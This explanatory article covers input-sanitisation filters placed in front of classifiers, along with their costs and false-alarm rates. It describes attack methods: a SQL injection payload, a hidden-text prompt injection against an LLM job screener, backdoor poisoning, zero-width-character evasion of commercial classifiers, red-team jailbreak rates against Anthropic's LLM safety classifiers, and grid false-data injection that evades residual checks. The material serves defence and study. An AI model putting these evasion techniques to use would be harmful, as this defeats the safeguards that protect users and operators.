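# Filtering Malicious Inputs Before They Reach a Classifier

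## What a filter in front of a classifier does

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It might label an email "spam" or "legitimate", or a photograph of a road sign "stop" or "speed limit". Most classifiers now learn to do this from labelled examples, and anyone who profits from a wrong answer has a reason to tamper with what the classifier receives. One family of defences leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a filter, also called a sanitisation wrapper, in front of it. The filter examines every input, then passes it on, rejects it or rewrites it. The practice comes from ordinary software security, where developers clean what users type into a web form before it reaches a database.

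### Pass, reject or rewrite

Write C for the classifier, a function that takes an input x and returns a label. The filter is a second function g, which takes the same x and returns either an input for C or the symbol ⊥, meaning "reject". Together they form a wrapped classifier W:

W(x) = C(g(x)) if g(x) ≠ ⊥, and W(x) = ⊥ otherwise.

Suppose x is a photograph of a stop sign on which someone has put a few stickers, positioned to make C label the photograph "speed limit". If the filter passes the photograph, then g(x) = x, so C receives the original photograph and the attack succeeds.

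If the filter rejects an input, C never runs, and the rest of the system has to act without a label. A car might slow down or hand control to the driver. But for many uses, no simple heuristic identifies a safe response to an invalid input, according to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), which draws on an examination of deployed systems with millions of users.

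If the filter rewrites the photograph x, for example by smoothing away fine detail, then C labels the result, g(x) = x′, instead of x. The smoothing may leave enough of the stickers for the attack to still work. It may also blur the digits on an untouched speed-limit sign, causing C to mislabel a sign it would have labeled correctly.

A filter that only passes or rejects is a detector, and one that rewrites inputs and then passes them on is a purifier. Some systems do both jobs. *MagNet* (2017), an early defence for image classifiers, relies on an autoencoder AE, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − AE(x)‖², averaged over the training examples. A network that has practised only on ordinary images tends to reproduce those well and unusual ones badly, so the size of the error gives a rough measure of how unusual an image is. *On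 the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the defence as two stages in series, which for some threshold t amounts to this:

g(x) = ⊥ if ‖x − AE(x)‖ > t, and g(x) = AE(x) otherwise.

The filter rejects images that are far from ordinary ones and rewrites the rest, which is meant to bring them closer to ordinary images before the classifier C labels them. C therefore never receives an original image, even when the sender is honest.

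The notation allows g to use C. For instance, a detector may reject an input because C's confidence in its answer is low. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option (2021)*, a survey of models that may decline to answer, calls a rejector "dependent" if it relies on the predictor in this way and "separated" if it does not. Developers can add either kind to a trained model without changing C.

### The origin in software security

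Evtimov and colleagues describe input sanitisation as a standard security practice with two forms. Programmers reject inputs that would overflow their allotted memory, and web applications strip certain characters from form input before it reaches a database, to guard against SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases.

MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, works through an example. A website lets users search for items that they own. The program builds its database command by pasting the user's search term between two quotation marks, so that for a user named wiley the command reads:

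`SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = '...'`

An attacker enters `name' OR 'a'='a` as the search term. The apostrophe after "name" closes the quotation early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command:

`SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'name' OR 'a'='a'`

Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every row, and the database returns everyone's items. On database servers that accept several commands at once, a similar string can delete the whole table.

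A filter that strips apostrophes stops this attack, but it also turns the surname O'Reilly into OReilly, so the database stores the wrong name. MITRE uses the case to show the limits of checking input, since the name passes validation but contains the character that makes the attack possible. Even in secure programming, where filtering began, it usually backs up some other protection. MITRE's catalogue recommends that programmers escape or quote special characters properly, or use parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the text cannot alter it. It treats validation as an additional layer. GitHub's *Validate all the things* (2022), a guide for open-source developers, also ranks input validation as a secondary defence, though it recommends it as perhaps the most useful habit in secure programming.

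Websites that let users post formatted text face a related problem, because HTML, the language of web pages, can carry programs as well as formatting. An HTML sanitiser writes a new version of the user's document. It may keep tags such as `<b>` and `<em>`, which make text bold or emphasised, and drop `<script>`, which runs code. The sanitiser can use an allowlist, which names what may stay, or a denylist, which names what must go. CodePath's *Prefer whitelisting over blacklisting* explains that a denylist allows anything not on it by default, while an allowlist denies anything not on it.

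Leaving a dangerous tag off a denylist is much worse than leaving a harmless tag off an allowlist, which only loses users a bit of formatting and will probably draw a complaint. The gap in the denylist gives attackers a way in, and the developer may not notice it until an attack. A complete denylist can also become incomplete when the HTML standard gains a feature.

MITRE's *CWE-184*, the catalogue's entry on incomplete lists of disallowed inputs, gives several examples. One filter removed the word "script" in lower case but missed it in capitals. Another blocked web addresses beginning with "http" and "https" but allowed "ftp". A third stopped .EXE files from running automatically but accepted .LNK files, which an attacker could use just as effectively. In each case the developer had listed the best-known bad inputs, but the attacker needed only one that was not on the list. MITRE adds that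 a single character can have too many encodings for anyone to be confident of listing them all. It advises developers to use denylists to spot suspicious activity and to rely on other mechanisms for protection.

The same entry contains a warning that rewriting input can help an attacker. In its example, a program replaces each apostrophe with an HTML code that ends in a semicolon, then passes the text to the operating system's command line, where a semicolon separates commands. If an attacker types an apostrophe followed by a command, the filter adds the semicolon that lets the attacker's command run separately.

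### Attacks on classifiers

Attackers can target a classifier through the examples it learns from or the inputs it later labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, groups attacks partly by which of the two they target.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at the time of use so that the trained classifier gets it wrong, without changing the classifier itself. Researchers have done this by putting stickers on real stop signs, and others have printed eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for somebody else.

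Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker alters the training data. In one of the first examples, researchers attacked a spam classifier by training it on spam emails filled with words that appear in legitimate mail. The classifier learned to associate those words with spam and blocked so many legitimate messages that it was of little use.

A backdoor trigger is a pattern that makes a poisoned classifier output the class the attacker chose. The first such attack, BadNets (2017), added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The resulting classifier assigned that class to any later image with the patch. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor attacks need control over both training data and later inputs, so a defender can try to find the patched images before training or detect the patch in later inputs.

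In prompt injection, a language model treats text in the material it is given to process as an instruction. People increasingly use language models as classifiers too. For example, a company might have one sort job applications into "interview" and "decline", and an applicant might use white text on a white background to tell the model to answer "interview". This closely resembles SQL injection, where input supplied as data also ends up working as a command.

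These attacks explain why "data sanitisation" has two uses in the literature. Vassilev and colleagues use "training data sanitization" for the removal of poisoned examples before a classifier learns from them, whereas Evtimov and colleagues mean the cleaning of inputs at the time of use. Both belong to the subject, although the formal picture differs slightly: a filter on training data takes a whole dataset D and returns a cleaned one, and it leaves the learning procedure unchanged, while the classifier that comes out will generally be a different one. (A third sense of the term, the secure erasure of hard disks and other storage media, has nothing to do with either.)

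### Measuring a filter

To test a defence against evasion, researchers first limit how much the attacker may change an input. This limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε, is the largest distance allowed between an original input x and its altered version x̂, so d(x, x̂) ≤ ε for some distance measure d. For images, d is often the largest change to any single colour value. Colour values normally run from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each one by up to 8, which a viewer may well not notice. If every altered value stays between 0 and 255, as in legitimate inputs, the attack is in-range and a check on the range of values will not detect it.

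The budget is an assumption of the analysis, and real attackers can ignore it. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, which are easy to do and can change individual pixels far more than a small ε would permit.

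When an attacker can change an input by at most a distance ε, the usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines true robust accuracy by the worst case over every input within distance ε of the original, and nobody can check all of those inputs for a large neural network. A reported figure therefore tends to be too high, and it falls when somebody finds a better attack. Tramèr put the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, at about 79% for ε = 4/255 without additional training data.

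A wrapped classifier needs a slightly different definition, because it may also answer ⊥. In Tramèr's version, W is robust on an input x with true label y when two conditions hold:

W(x) = y, and W(x̂) is either y or ⊥ for every x̂ within distance ε of x.

The second condition gives the filter credit for rejecting an altered input. The first is needed because a filter that rejected everything would satisfy the second perfectly and be useless. Whether rejection deserves full credit depends on the application. A spam filter can hold back a doubtful message with little harm, but an attacker who can make a car's vision system reject every road sign has still interfered with the car.

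A filter's effectiveness also depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker unaware of the filter searches for an x̂ that C mislabels, and the filter may well catch or repair it. An adaptive attacker knows g and searches for an x̂ that g does not reject and for which C(g(x̂)) is wrong. Evtimov and colleagues note that attackers who know the defence have consistently defeated defences with high reported robust accuracy. Tests against unaware attackers therefore provide little evidence of how well a filter will work against adaptive ones.

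Detectors have two further scores. The true positive rate is the share of malicious inputs that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering a threshold such as MagNet's t catches more attacks but also blocks more honest users. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 950 attacks and 9,990 benign inputs, so more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. A purifier raises no alarms, but it harms honest users when its rewriting makes C mislabel benign inputs that C had labelled correctly.

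All of these scores depend on someone being able to sort inputs into malicious and benign. For the web form, the grammar of SQL largely determines which inputs are malicious, because it defines which characters can turn text into a command, but a photograph has no such grammar. Evtimov and colleagues say that a driving system should treat a projected image of a road sign as invalid, and that a voice-command system should do the same with a recorded voice, but they concede that "input validity itself is ill-defined for many systems and applications". Anyone who builds the filter g has to give it some definition of validity, as a list, a threshold or a trained model.

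## What keeping the filter separate from the model gains and costs

A developer who learns of a new attack could also change the classifier itself. The best-known method is adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled attack examples to the training data and retrains the model. The developer could counter the stickers on stop signs by collecting photographs of stickered signs, labelling them "stop" and retraining C. Evtimov and colleagues recommend leaving the model unchanged and guarding it with separate defences, mainly because other software depends on the model's outputs. They also found separate defences more scalable in the systems they examined.

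### Why retraining is slow

Suppose a mail provider uses a classifier to give every message a spam score between 0 and 1, and stores the scores. Another team's program suspends any account whose outgoing messages average more than 0.7 over a month. The provider then retrains the classifier to resist a new trick. The new version separates spam from legitimate mail better, but it gives typical spam 0.65 instead of 0.8, so the other team's program stops suspending spammers. Lowering the threshold immediately would not fully fix this, because for the next month each account's average will mix old and new scores.

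Evtimov and colleagues observed dependencies of this kind in deployed systems. Code that processes a model's outputs may depend on those outputs following a particular distribution. If a system uses stored outputs, engineers have to run the old model alongside the new one until the new one has produced enough data for them to adapt the code. The vulnerability stays open until then, often for a long time. With a separate filter, engineers can ship a "hot" patch, a quick fix to a running system, because C still gives the same output for the same input.

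The developers may not know whose software a new model would break. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) discusses "undeclared consumers", programs that use a model's output without its developers' knowledge, and "correction cascades", in which a small improvement to one model makes a system built on it perform worse. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still lists both problems.

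A filter can cause some of the same trouble. If a purifier rewrites every message, the spam scores shift even though C has not changed, and the account-suspension program may fail as it did after retraining. A detector doesn't change the scores of the messages it passes, but downstream code has to handle ⊥ when it rejects one. The argument from downstream code is therefore strongest for a detector that rejects few honest inputs.

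Brink, van Stijn and colleagues, in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, view adversarial training more favourably. They call it relatively straightforward to apply even after deployment, since developers can add the attack examples when they retrain the model. That may well be true of a model whose labels feed a single program, but it is less plausible when the model's scores feed a dozen. Neither source settles the matter, because the white paper reviews published research without testing the defences in practice, and Evtimov and colleagues, who had full access to deployed systems, give no figures for how long a patch takes by either method.

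Adversarial training also protects mainly against attacks the developer thought to include, so Brink and colleagues advise repeating it periodically with new examples. Filters have the same problem. Evtimov and colleagues describe a game of "whack-a-mole" in which attackers adapt both to retrained models and to separate models that reject bad inputs. Each round should take less time with a filter than with retraining.

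A company that rents a classifier from a supplier usually cannot retrain it, so any filter the company adds has to be separate from the model. A researcher at the University of Auckland uses the term "black-box defence" for cases like this, where the defender has limited access to the model and cannot change its parameters.

### How independent the filter is

A filter that runs as a separate program can still depend on the classifier to varying degrees. *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders* (2019) gives two tests for this. A defence is "unintrusive" if it leaves the protected model's weights, layers and other internal state alone, and "black-box compatible" if it needs nothing from the model except its output decisions. The table separates four degrees of dependence. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes on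 the way to its answer, and gradients measure how sharply its output responds to small changes.

| What the filter relies on | Works through an interface that only returns answers | Can move to another model as it is | Leaves C unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input alone | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| C's answers to queries | Yes, if the answers are detailed enough | Only after new tuning | Yes |
| C's gradients or activations | No | No | Yes |
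| Training together with C | No | No | No |

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) reviews detectors with every degree of separation from the classifier. One research group trained a completely separate network to tell clean images from attacked ones. Another detector, NSS, checks whether an image has the statistical regularities of natural photographs. A company could put filters like these in front of several classifiers and upgrade any classifier without changing the filter. But a filter with no information about the classifier cannot tell a harmless oddity from one that would change the classifier's answer.

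Feature squeezing, by contrast, runs C more than once. The filter makes a copy of the image with fewer colours and less fine detail, runs C on both the copy and the original, and rejects the image if the two answers differ too much. This works through an interface but requires extra calls. It works less well if the interface returns only a label, because the filter then can't detect small shifts in C's confidence. Brink and colleagues recommend that suppliers return only labels, because detailed outputs help attackers copy a model. Following that advice makes this sort of filter harder for customers to build.

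Developers can also query C to build a filter that then runs without querying it. *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a purifier for developers who have neither C's parameters nor its training data. They generate synthetic images and use model-stealing techniques to train a substitute for C. The purifier removes noise from each incoming image, and a second network, trained using the substitute, restores the detail that C needs. In tests on CIFAR-10, the purifier raised accuracy on attacked images by about 39% and 32% against attackers who had made their own substitutes by the same method. Because developers fit the purifier to a substitute for one version of C, a new version may need a new purifier.

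Other detectors use C's internal state. One computes the size of C's gradients at each layer, and another, NIC, trains a small classifier for every layer to recognise unusual activations. These detectors need full access to C. Retraining C changes its activations, so the detector has to be refitted as well, and the two can no longer be updated on separate schedules.

In the least separate designs, some researchers retrain C with an extra "adversarial" class or with a training objective that pushes clean and attacked inputs further apart. Such a system may still have a component that rejects inputs, but installing it means replacing the classifier, which causes the downstream problems that Evtimov and colleagues wanted to avoid.

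Looking inside the model can improve detection. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested several detectors on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, against attackers who knew everything about the classifier. NIC, which uses information from the classifier's layers, caught all of the attacks, compared with an average of 45% for NSS and 29% for feature squeezing. But LID also uses the layers and caught only 46%, so access to them does not guarantee a high detection rate.

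Attackers also benefit from knowing the classifier, which an independent filter does not conceal. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) studied methods of cleaning images before classification. It reports that its best defences stopped 90% of attacks when the attacker lacked access to the model, but only 60% when the model's architecture and parameters were public.

### Delay, computing and lost accuracy

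A detector can run at the same time as C, with the system holding back C's answer until the detector finishes. The detector then adds delay only if it is slower than C. A purifier has to finish first, because C needs the rewritten input. Aldahdooh and colleagues found that NSS added no delay, since it can work in parallel, while feature squeezing added some because it first has to produce altered images. NIC had the highest overhead of the detectors they compared, up to 28% on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. Purifiers built on diffusion models, a kind of image generator, can need far more computing than the classifier they protect.

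The delay a separate filter adds matters more when the model behind it is fast. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reports tests of a filter that combines fixed rules, a safety classifier and checks by language models. The filter added at most 118 milliseconds for 95% of requests, within the system's limit of 150. The large language models in the same study took more than four seconds by the same measure, so the filter would add less than 3% to their response time. Adding the same delay to an image classifier that answers in 10 milliseconds would make the system more than ten times slower.

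Companies that run language models have published some of the few production figures for computing cost. Anthropic's first-generation filter, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the cost of a later design with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and a more expensive one checks only what the cheap one flags. The cheap classifier costs about a third as much as the expensive one and flags about 10% of traffic. If the expensive classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs on average

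1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units.

The cascade therefore costs less than half as much as running the expensive classifier on every input, and the cheap classifier accounts for 77% of the cascade's cost.

Anthropic then replaced the lightweight classifier with a probe, a very simple detector that reads activations the language model has already computed, and added a similar probe to the second stage. This reduced the compute required by a further factor of eight but made the filter less independent of the model. A probe has to fit the activations of the model it reads, whereas an external classifier can guard a different model without changes.

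According to *Exstill* (2026), which draws on the companies' own descriptions, Anthropic estimates its overhead at roughly 1% of computing, and Google DeepMind has a similar cascade that sends about 8% of traffic to its larger model. OpenAI sometimes runs a slow check asynchronously so that the user does not have to wait for it, but an answer may then reach the user before the check has finished.

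Shrinking the detector is a cruder way to save computing and can greatly increase false alarms. In *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a study of detectors for attacks on internet-connected devices, the full-sized detector flagged 28.6% of benign records as attacks. After the researchers removed 80% of the connections in every layer, the average rose to 56.3%. The rate varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and some versions flagged more than four in five benign records. Leaving the first layer intact lowered the average to 30.8%.

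A purifier's main drawback may be the damage it does to benign inputs, and Brink and colleagues advise developers to check how much useful information a filter destroys. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its purifier lowers C's accuracy on benign inputs from 95% to 92%. The purifier then causes about 30,000 additional mistakes a day to stop at most 100 attacks. The University of Auckland researcher says few of these defences have reached real applications, partly because they perform poorly on clean inputs and are tied to particular models.

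### The filter as something to maintain and attack

The traffic that a filter handles changes over time, and a threshold that worked last year may not work now, so the filter needs a monitor to detect these changes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested such a monitor on four safety classifiers. It detected 91.5% of the changes but also raised an alarm in 5.6% of control runs, where nothing had changed. Somebody has to deal with these false alarms.

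Attackers can also target the filter. Evtimov and colleagues expect that models trained to recognise bad inputs are likely to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, and they leave open whether one input can fool both the filter and the classifier. They also found little data for training these models. The standard collection for detecting fake voice recordings had 18,000 utterances, while a collection for recognising spoken commands had more than 65,000. An attacker can draw on a far wider range of inputs than either collection contains.

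They also found that many of the vulnerabilities came from the code that combined the outputs of several models, and that making each model more accurate did not fix them. This is a reason to avoid adding components, including a wrapper, because the code that connects them can introduce similar mistakes. For example, a program might treat ⊥ as "no objection" and let the input through. Keeping the filter separate makes it easier to replace, but the connection between filter and classifier also needs testing.

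### When most alarms are false

To see how quickly false alarms take over as attacks get rarer, let π be the share of inputs that are malicious, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

On the same 1,000,000 inputs a day, 100 of them malicious, a detector with T = 95% and F = 1% catches 95 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 benign inputs. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real. Raising T to 100% would catch five more attacks but barely change that share, whereas lowering F to 0.1% would increase it to nearly 9%.

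This result has been familiar in computer security since *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied it to systems that search computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small office that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% would be real. Axelsson doubted that designers could reach the lower rate while still catching most intrusions, and he expected staff who received mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them. He cited old advice to defeat burglar alarms in the daytime, when the guards are used to false alarms.

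Current detectors often fall far short of his figure. In the Tiny-ImageNet tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues, average false positive rates ran from 0.9% for MagNet to 21.9% for NSS. But MagNet caught only 1.2% of the attacks, so it flagged attacked images hardly more often than clean ones. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) calculates that cutting the false positive rate from 5.5% to 2.0% reduces false alerts from about 2,750 an hour to 1,000 on a network with 50,000 connections an hour. It describes this as the difference between an overwhelmed team and one that can function, but 1,000 an hour is still one every 3.6 seconds.

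Anthropic's production filters do much better. The first generation raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Cunningham and colleagues report that the later system flagged 0.05% of production traffic while running in the background without affecting users. If a detector had a false positive rate of 0.05% and still caught 95 of the 100 attacks in the example, it would raise about 500 false alarms a day, and 16% of its alarms would be real.

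A cascade also helps, since an alarm from the low-compute first stage leads to another check instead of a refusal. If a second detector with the same error rates examined the 10,094 flagged inputs and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 90 attacks and 100 benign inputs would remain flagged. Nearly half of the final alarms would then be real. But two detectors trained on similar data will probably share some mistakes, which reduces the gain.

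If the filter rejects inputs automatically, nobody has to read the alarms, but false alarms still do harm. The single detector in the example rejects 105 legitimate inputs for every attack it stops. That may be acceptable when an attack could empty a bank account and a legitimate user only has to try again, but it is much harder to justify when the filter blocks job applications.

### What happens when attackers try again

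Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt gets past the filter with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a filter that stops 95% of attempts, p = 0.05. The attacker's chance is 51% after 14 attempts and 92% after 50.

Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate the attacker's chances. A filter with no random element always gives the same result for the same input, so resending a blocked input achieves nothing. Even 50 different attempts may share the feature that the filter detects. In the extreme case where 5% of attack methods always work and the rest never do, an attacker who knows only one method has a 5% chance of success however often they try.

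Perhaps more often, the assumption makes the attacker look too weak, because people learn from rejections. Someone who can see how close an input came to passing can make small changes, keep the ones that help and have a much better input by attempt 50. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew every software component and all the model's parameters. They therefore suggest that a system stop processing and answering a sender's inputs after several wrong ones. If attempts are independent, a limit of five would reduce the attacker's chance of success from 92% to 23%, but an attacker who can open ten accounts can still make 50 attempts.

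A limit also catches some honest users. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, a user who sends 100 benign inputs has about a 0.3% chance of five or more false alarms. But the errors will not be independent for a user whose ordinary work resembles an attack, such as a chemist asking about toxic compounds, and that user may reach the limit within a day.

Evtimov and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks take a lot of effort, since perfect security is usually impossible. Cunningham and colleagues measured that effort by asking testers to make a protected language model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a weakness as serious if one method produced detailed answers to more than five of the questions. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older filter, about one per 53,000,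 and two in 226,000 queries to a newer one, about one per 113,000. They found five in 569,000 queries to a cascade that was cheaper to run, almost the same rate as for the newer filter, but they found them in less time, after 33 hours on average. The number of queries is therefore an incomplete measure of the effort an attack takes.

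## Checks on format, range and consistency

The filters that need the least computation apply rules a programmer wrote in advance. They usually parse the input first, then normalise it, then test the type and range of each value, and finally test whether the values agree with one another.

Suppose a classifier labels network connections "normal" or "attack", and each connection arrives as a line of text giving its protocol, duration, packet count and total bytes. Parsing splits the line into fields, and the filter rejects a line with a field missing. Normalising gives equivalent values a single form, so "TCP" and "tcp" both become "tcp". The type and range test rejects a duration of "abc" or −4 seconds. The consistency test compares fields to find values that can't both be right. For example, a record of 10 packets and 100 bytes must be wrong, because every packet in the common IPv4 format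 has a header of at least 20 bytes.

The order of a filter's steps matters. If the filter searches for a banned word before stripping invisible characters, an attacker can hide an invisible character in the middle of the word. The search misses the word, and the stripping then restores it for the classifier to read.

### Removing invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes several characters that have no width on the screen. In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) inserted them into the negative words of hateful tweets. A person still reads "hate", but a program receives an unfamiliar string. Many text classifiers look up each word in a fixed vocabulary and either drop words they cannot find or replace them with a general marker for unknown words.

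Pajola and Conti tested this attack on 12 commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, including sentiment analysers, hate-speech detectors and translators. It affected 11 of them, eight strongly. Google Translate turned an altered "I wanna kill you" into the Italian for "I love you". On Microsoft's sentiment service, the median negativity score of the tweets fell from 0.95 to 0.05 when they put an invisible character between every two adjacent letters in the negative words.

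A few lines of code stop the attack by rejecting any text that contains invisible characters or by deleting those characters. On VaderSentiment, a free sentiment analyser, the attack cut the median negativity score from 0.35 to 0, and deleting the characters restored the original distribution of scores. Pajola and Conti report the filter's effect only for that program, but it should work equally well for other classifiers. If the original text had no invisible characters, deletion recovers it exactly, so any classifier produces the same output as it would have without the attack.

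Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, found much the same with detectors of machine-written text. Their clean-up restored 97% of the attacked documents byte for byte. One detector wrongly flagged 98.5% of human-written documents containing invisible characters before the clean-up and 1.0% after it.

The rule works because ordinary English text almost never uses invisible characters. But Persian spelling uses one of them, and another joins several emoji into a single picture of a family. A filter for all languages therefore needs exceptions, which attackers can try to exploit.

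Look-alike letters are harder to clean up. An attacker can replace the Latin "a" with an identical-looking Cyrillic letter, and the filter needs a table to change it back. With a table of 47 pairs, Shill and Nandi restored detection of machine-written text to between 86% and 104% of its normal rate. A much larger table published with the Unicode standard reversed 98.0% of the substitutions, compared with 61.8% for the smaller table, but it failed to restore detection. It also caused four of the nine detectors to flag more unaltered human text as machine-written.

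Pajola and Conti describe their own filter as a patch rather than a general solution. Such a filter misses synonym substitution, for example. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in each document with synonyms, the share of machine-written documents caught by Binoculars, one of the better detectors, fell from 74% to 30%. The clean-up restored none of the documents, because every substitute was an ordinary English word and the filter had nothing to remove.

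### Attacks that keep every value legal

The same thing happens with numbers. A colour photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 high contains 3,072 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Scale them to lie between 0 and 1. A linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂ + b.

Say it answers "stop" when s is positive and "speed limit" otherwise, and that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. To raise the score, the attacker adds 8/255 to each value with a positive weight and subtracts 8/255 from each value with a negative weight. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total shift is

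3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

Reversing all the changes lowers the score by the same amount. The score of a stop sign photograph drops from 0.5 to −0.46, and the classifier labels it "speed limit". No value moves by more than about 3% of its range. Values that started at least 8/255 away from both 0 and 1 stay within the allowed range, and the attacker can make smaller changes to the few that started closer.

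Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect. If each value moved up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the typical shift would be 0.01 × 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017. The attack is about 55 times stronger because its thousands of tiny changes add up. A range test can't detect this because it checks each value separately. Narrowing the permitted range would not help much, since 0.53 is as plausible a pixel value as 0.50. A better rule would need some measurable difference between unaltered and altered images, and no rule can separate two sources that produce exactly the same images.

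Records with named fields give the attacker less freedom, because the fields constrain one another. Someone who edits only the byte count of a network record may produce an impossible combination. But an attacker who controls the connection can send extra packets of meaningless data, which raises the packet and byte counts together. The record then describes the traffic accurately and passes every check. A loan form may require the total debt to equal the sum of the listed debts. This stops an applicant who lowers only the total, but not one who also lowers a listed debt to match.

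Such rules confine the attacker to valid records. The protection they give depends on whether the classifier mislabels any valid record that still serves the attacker's purpose. The network attacker, for example, can add packets but cannot remove the ones that carry out the attack.

### The blind spot in a consistency test

Suppose three thermometers in the same tank read 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0 degrees. A filter computes their mean, adds up the squared deviations from it and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds 0.1. The mean is 10.0, so the sum is

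0.1² + (−0.1)² + 0² = 0.02.

If an attacker adds 2 to the first reading, the mean becomes 10.67 and the sum rises to about 3.09, which triggers the alarm. If the attacker adds 2 to all three, the mean becomes 12.0 and each reading is as far from it as before, so the sum stays at 0.02. Lowering the threshold cannot fix this, because the sum measures only how much the readings differ from one another.

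Electricity grids have the same weakness on a larger scale, as Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved. A control centre has to know quantities that it does not measure directly, so it estimates them from meters around the grid. Write x for the n unknown quantities and z for the m meter readings. In the simplified linear model that engineers often use,

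z = Hx + e,

where e is the measurement error and H is an m × n table of numbers that depends on how the power lines connect and on their electrical properties. The centre computes the estimate that best fits the readings,

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. Hx̂ is then what the meters should have read if the estimate were right. The centre compares that with what they did read, and assumes that some measurements are bad if the difference, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ. Engineers call this difference the residual.

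Now let the attacker choose any error c to introduce into the estimate and add a = Hc to the readings. Putting z + Hc into the formula gives a new estimate of x̂ + c, because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc is just c. The new residual is

‖(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖.

The residual is unchanged, so readings that passed the test before the attack will still pass it afterwards, for any threshold τ and any error c, however large. In the thermometer example, x is the tank's temperature, H is a column of three ones and c = 2.

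To carry out the attack, the attacker has to know H and alter the right meters, or their readings, before the control centre uses them. But the attacker may need to alter only a few meters. In simulations on a standard test grid with 300 buses (the points where lines meet), Liu and colleagues found that altering 10 of the 1,122 meters was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity.

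Keeping H secret may not be much protection. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) proposes an attack that does not need the electrical properties of the lines. Both this paper and *AC False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2024) use the more realistic nonlinear model z = h(x) + e. In that model the attacker can add h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) to the readings. The false state x̂ + c then fits the false readings exactly as well as x̂ fitted the true ones. Unlike Hc, the added amount depends on x̂, so the attacker must also know something about the grid's current condition.

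### Closing the blind spot

One defense is to protect some of the sensors. If the attacker cannot alter the third thermometer, adding 2 to the other two produces a disagreement that the test can detect. On a grid, each protected meter forces one entry of Hc to be zero. If the protected meters alone can determine all n unknowns, the only solution is c = 0, and no attack can leave the residual unchanged in this way. But this requires at least n protected meters. The linear model of the 300-bus grid has roughly one unknown per bus, so about 300 of the 1,122 meters would need protection.

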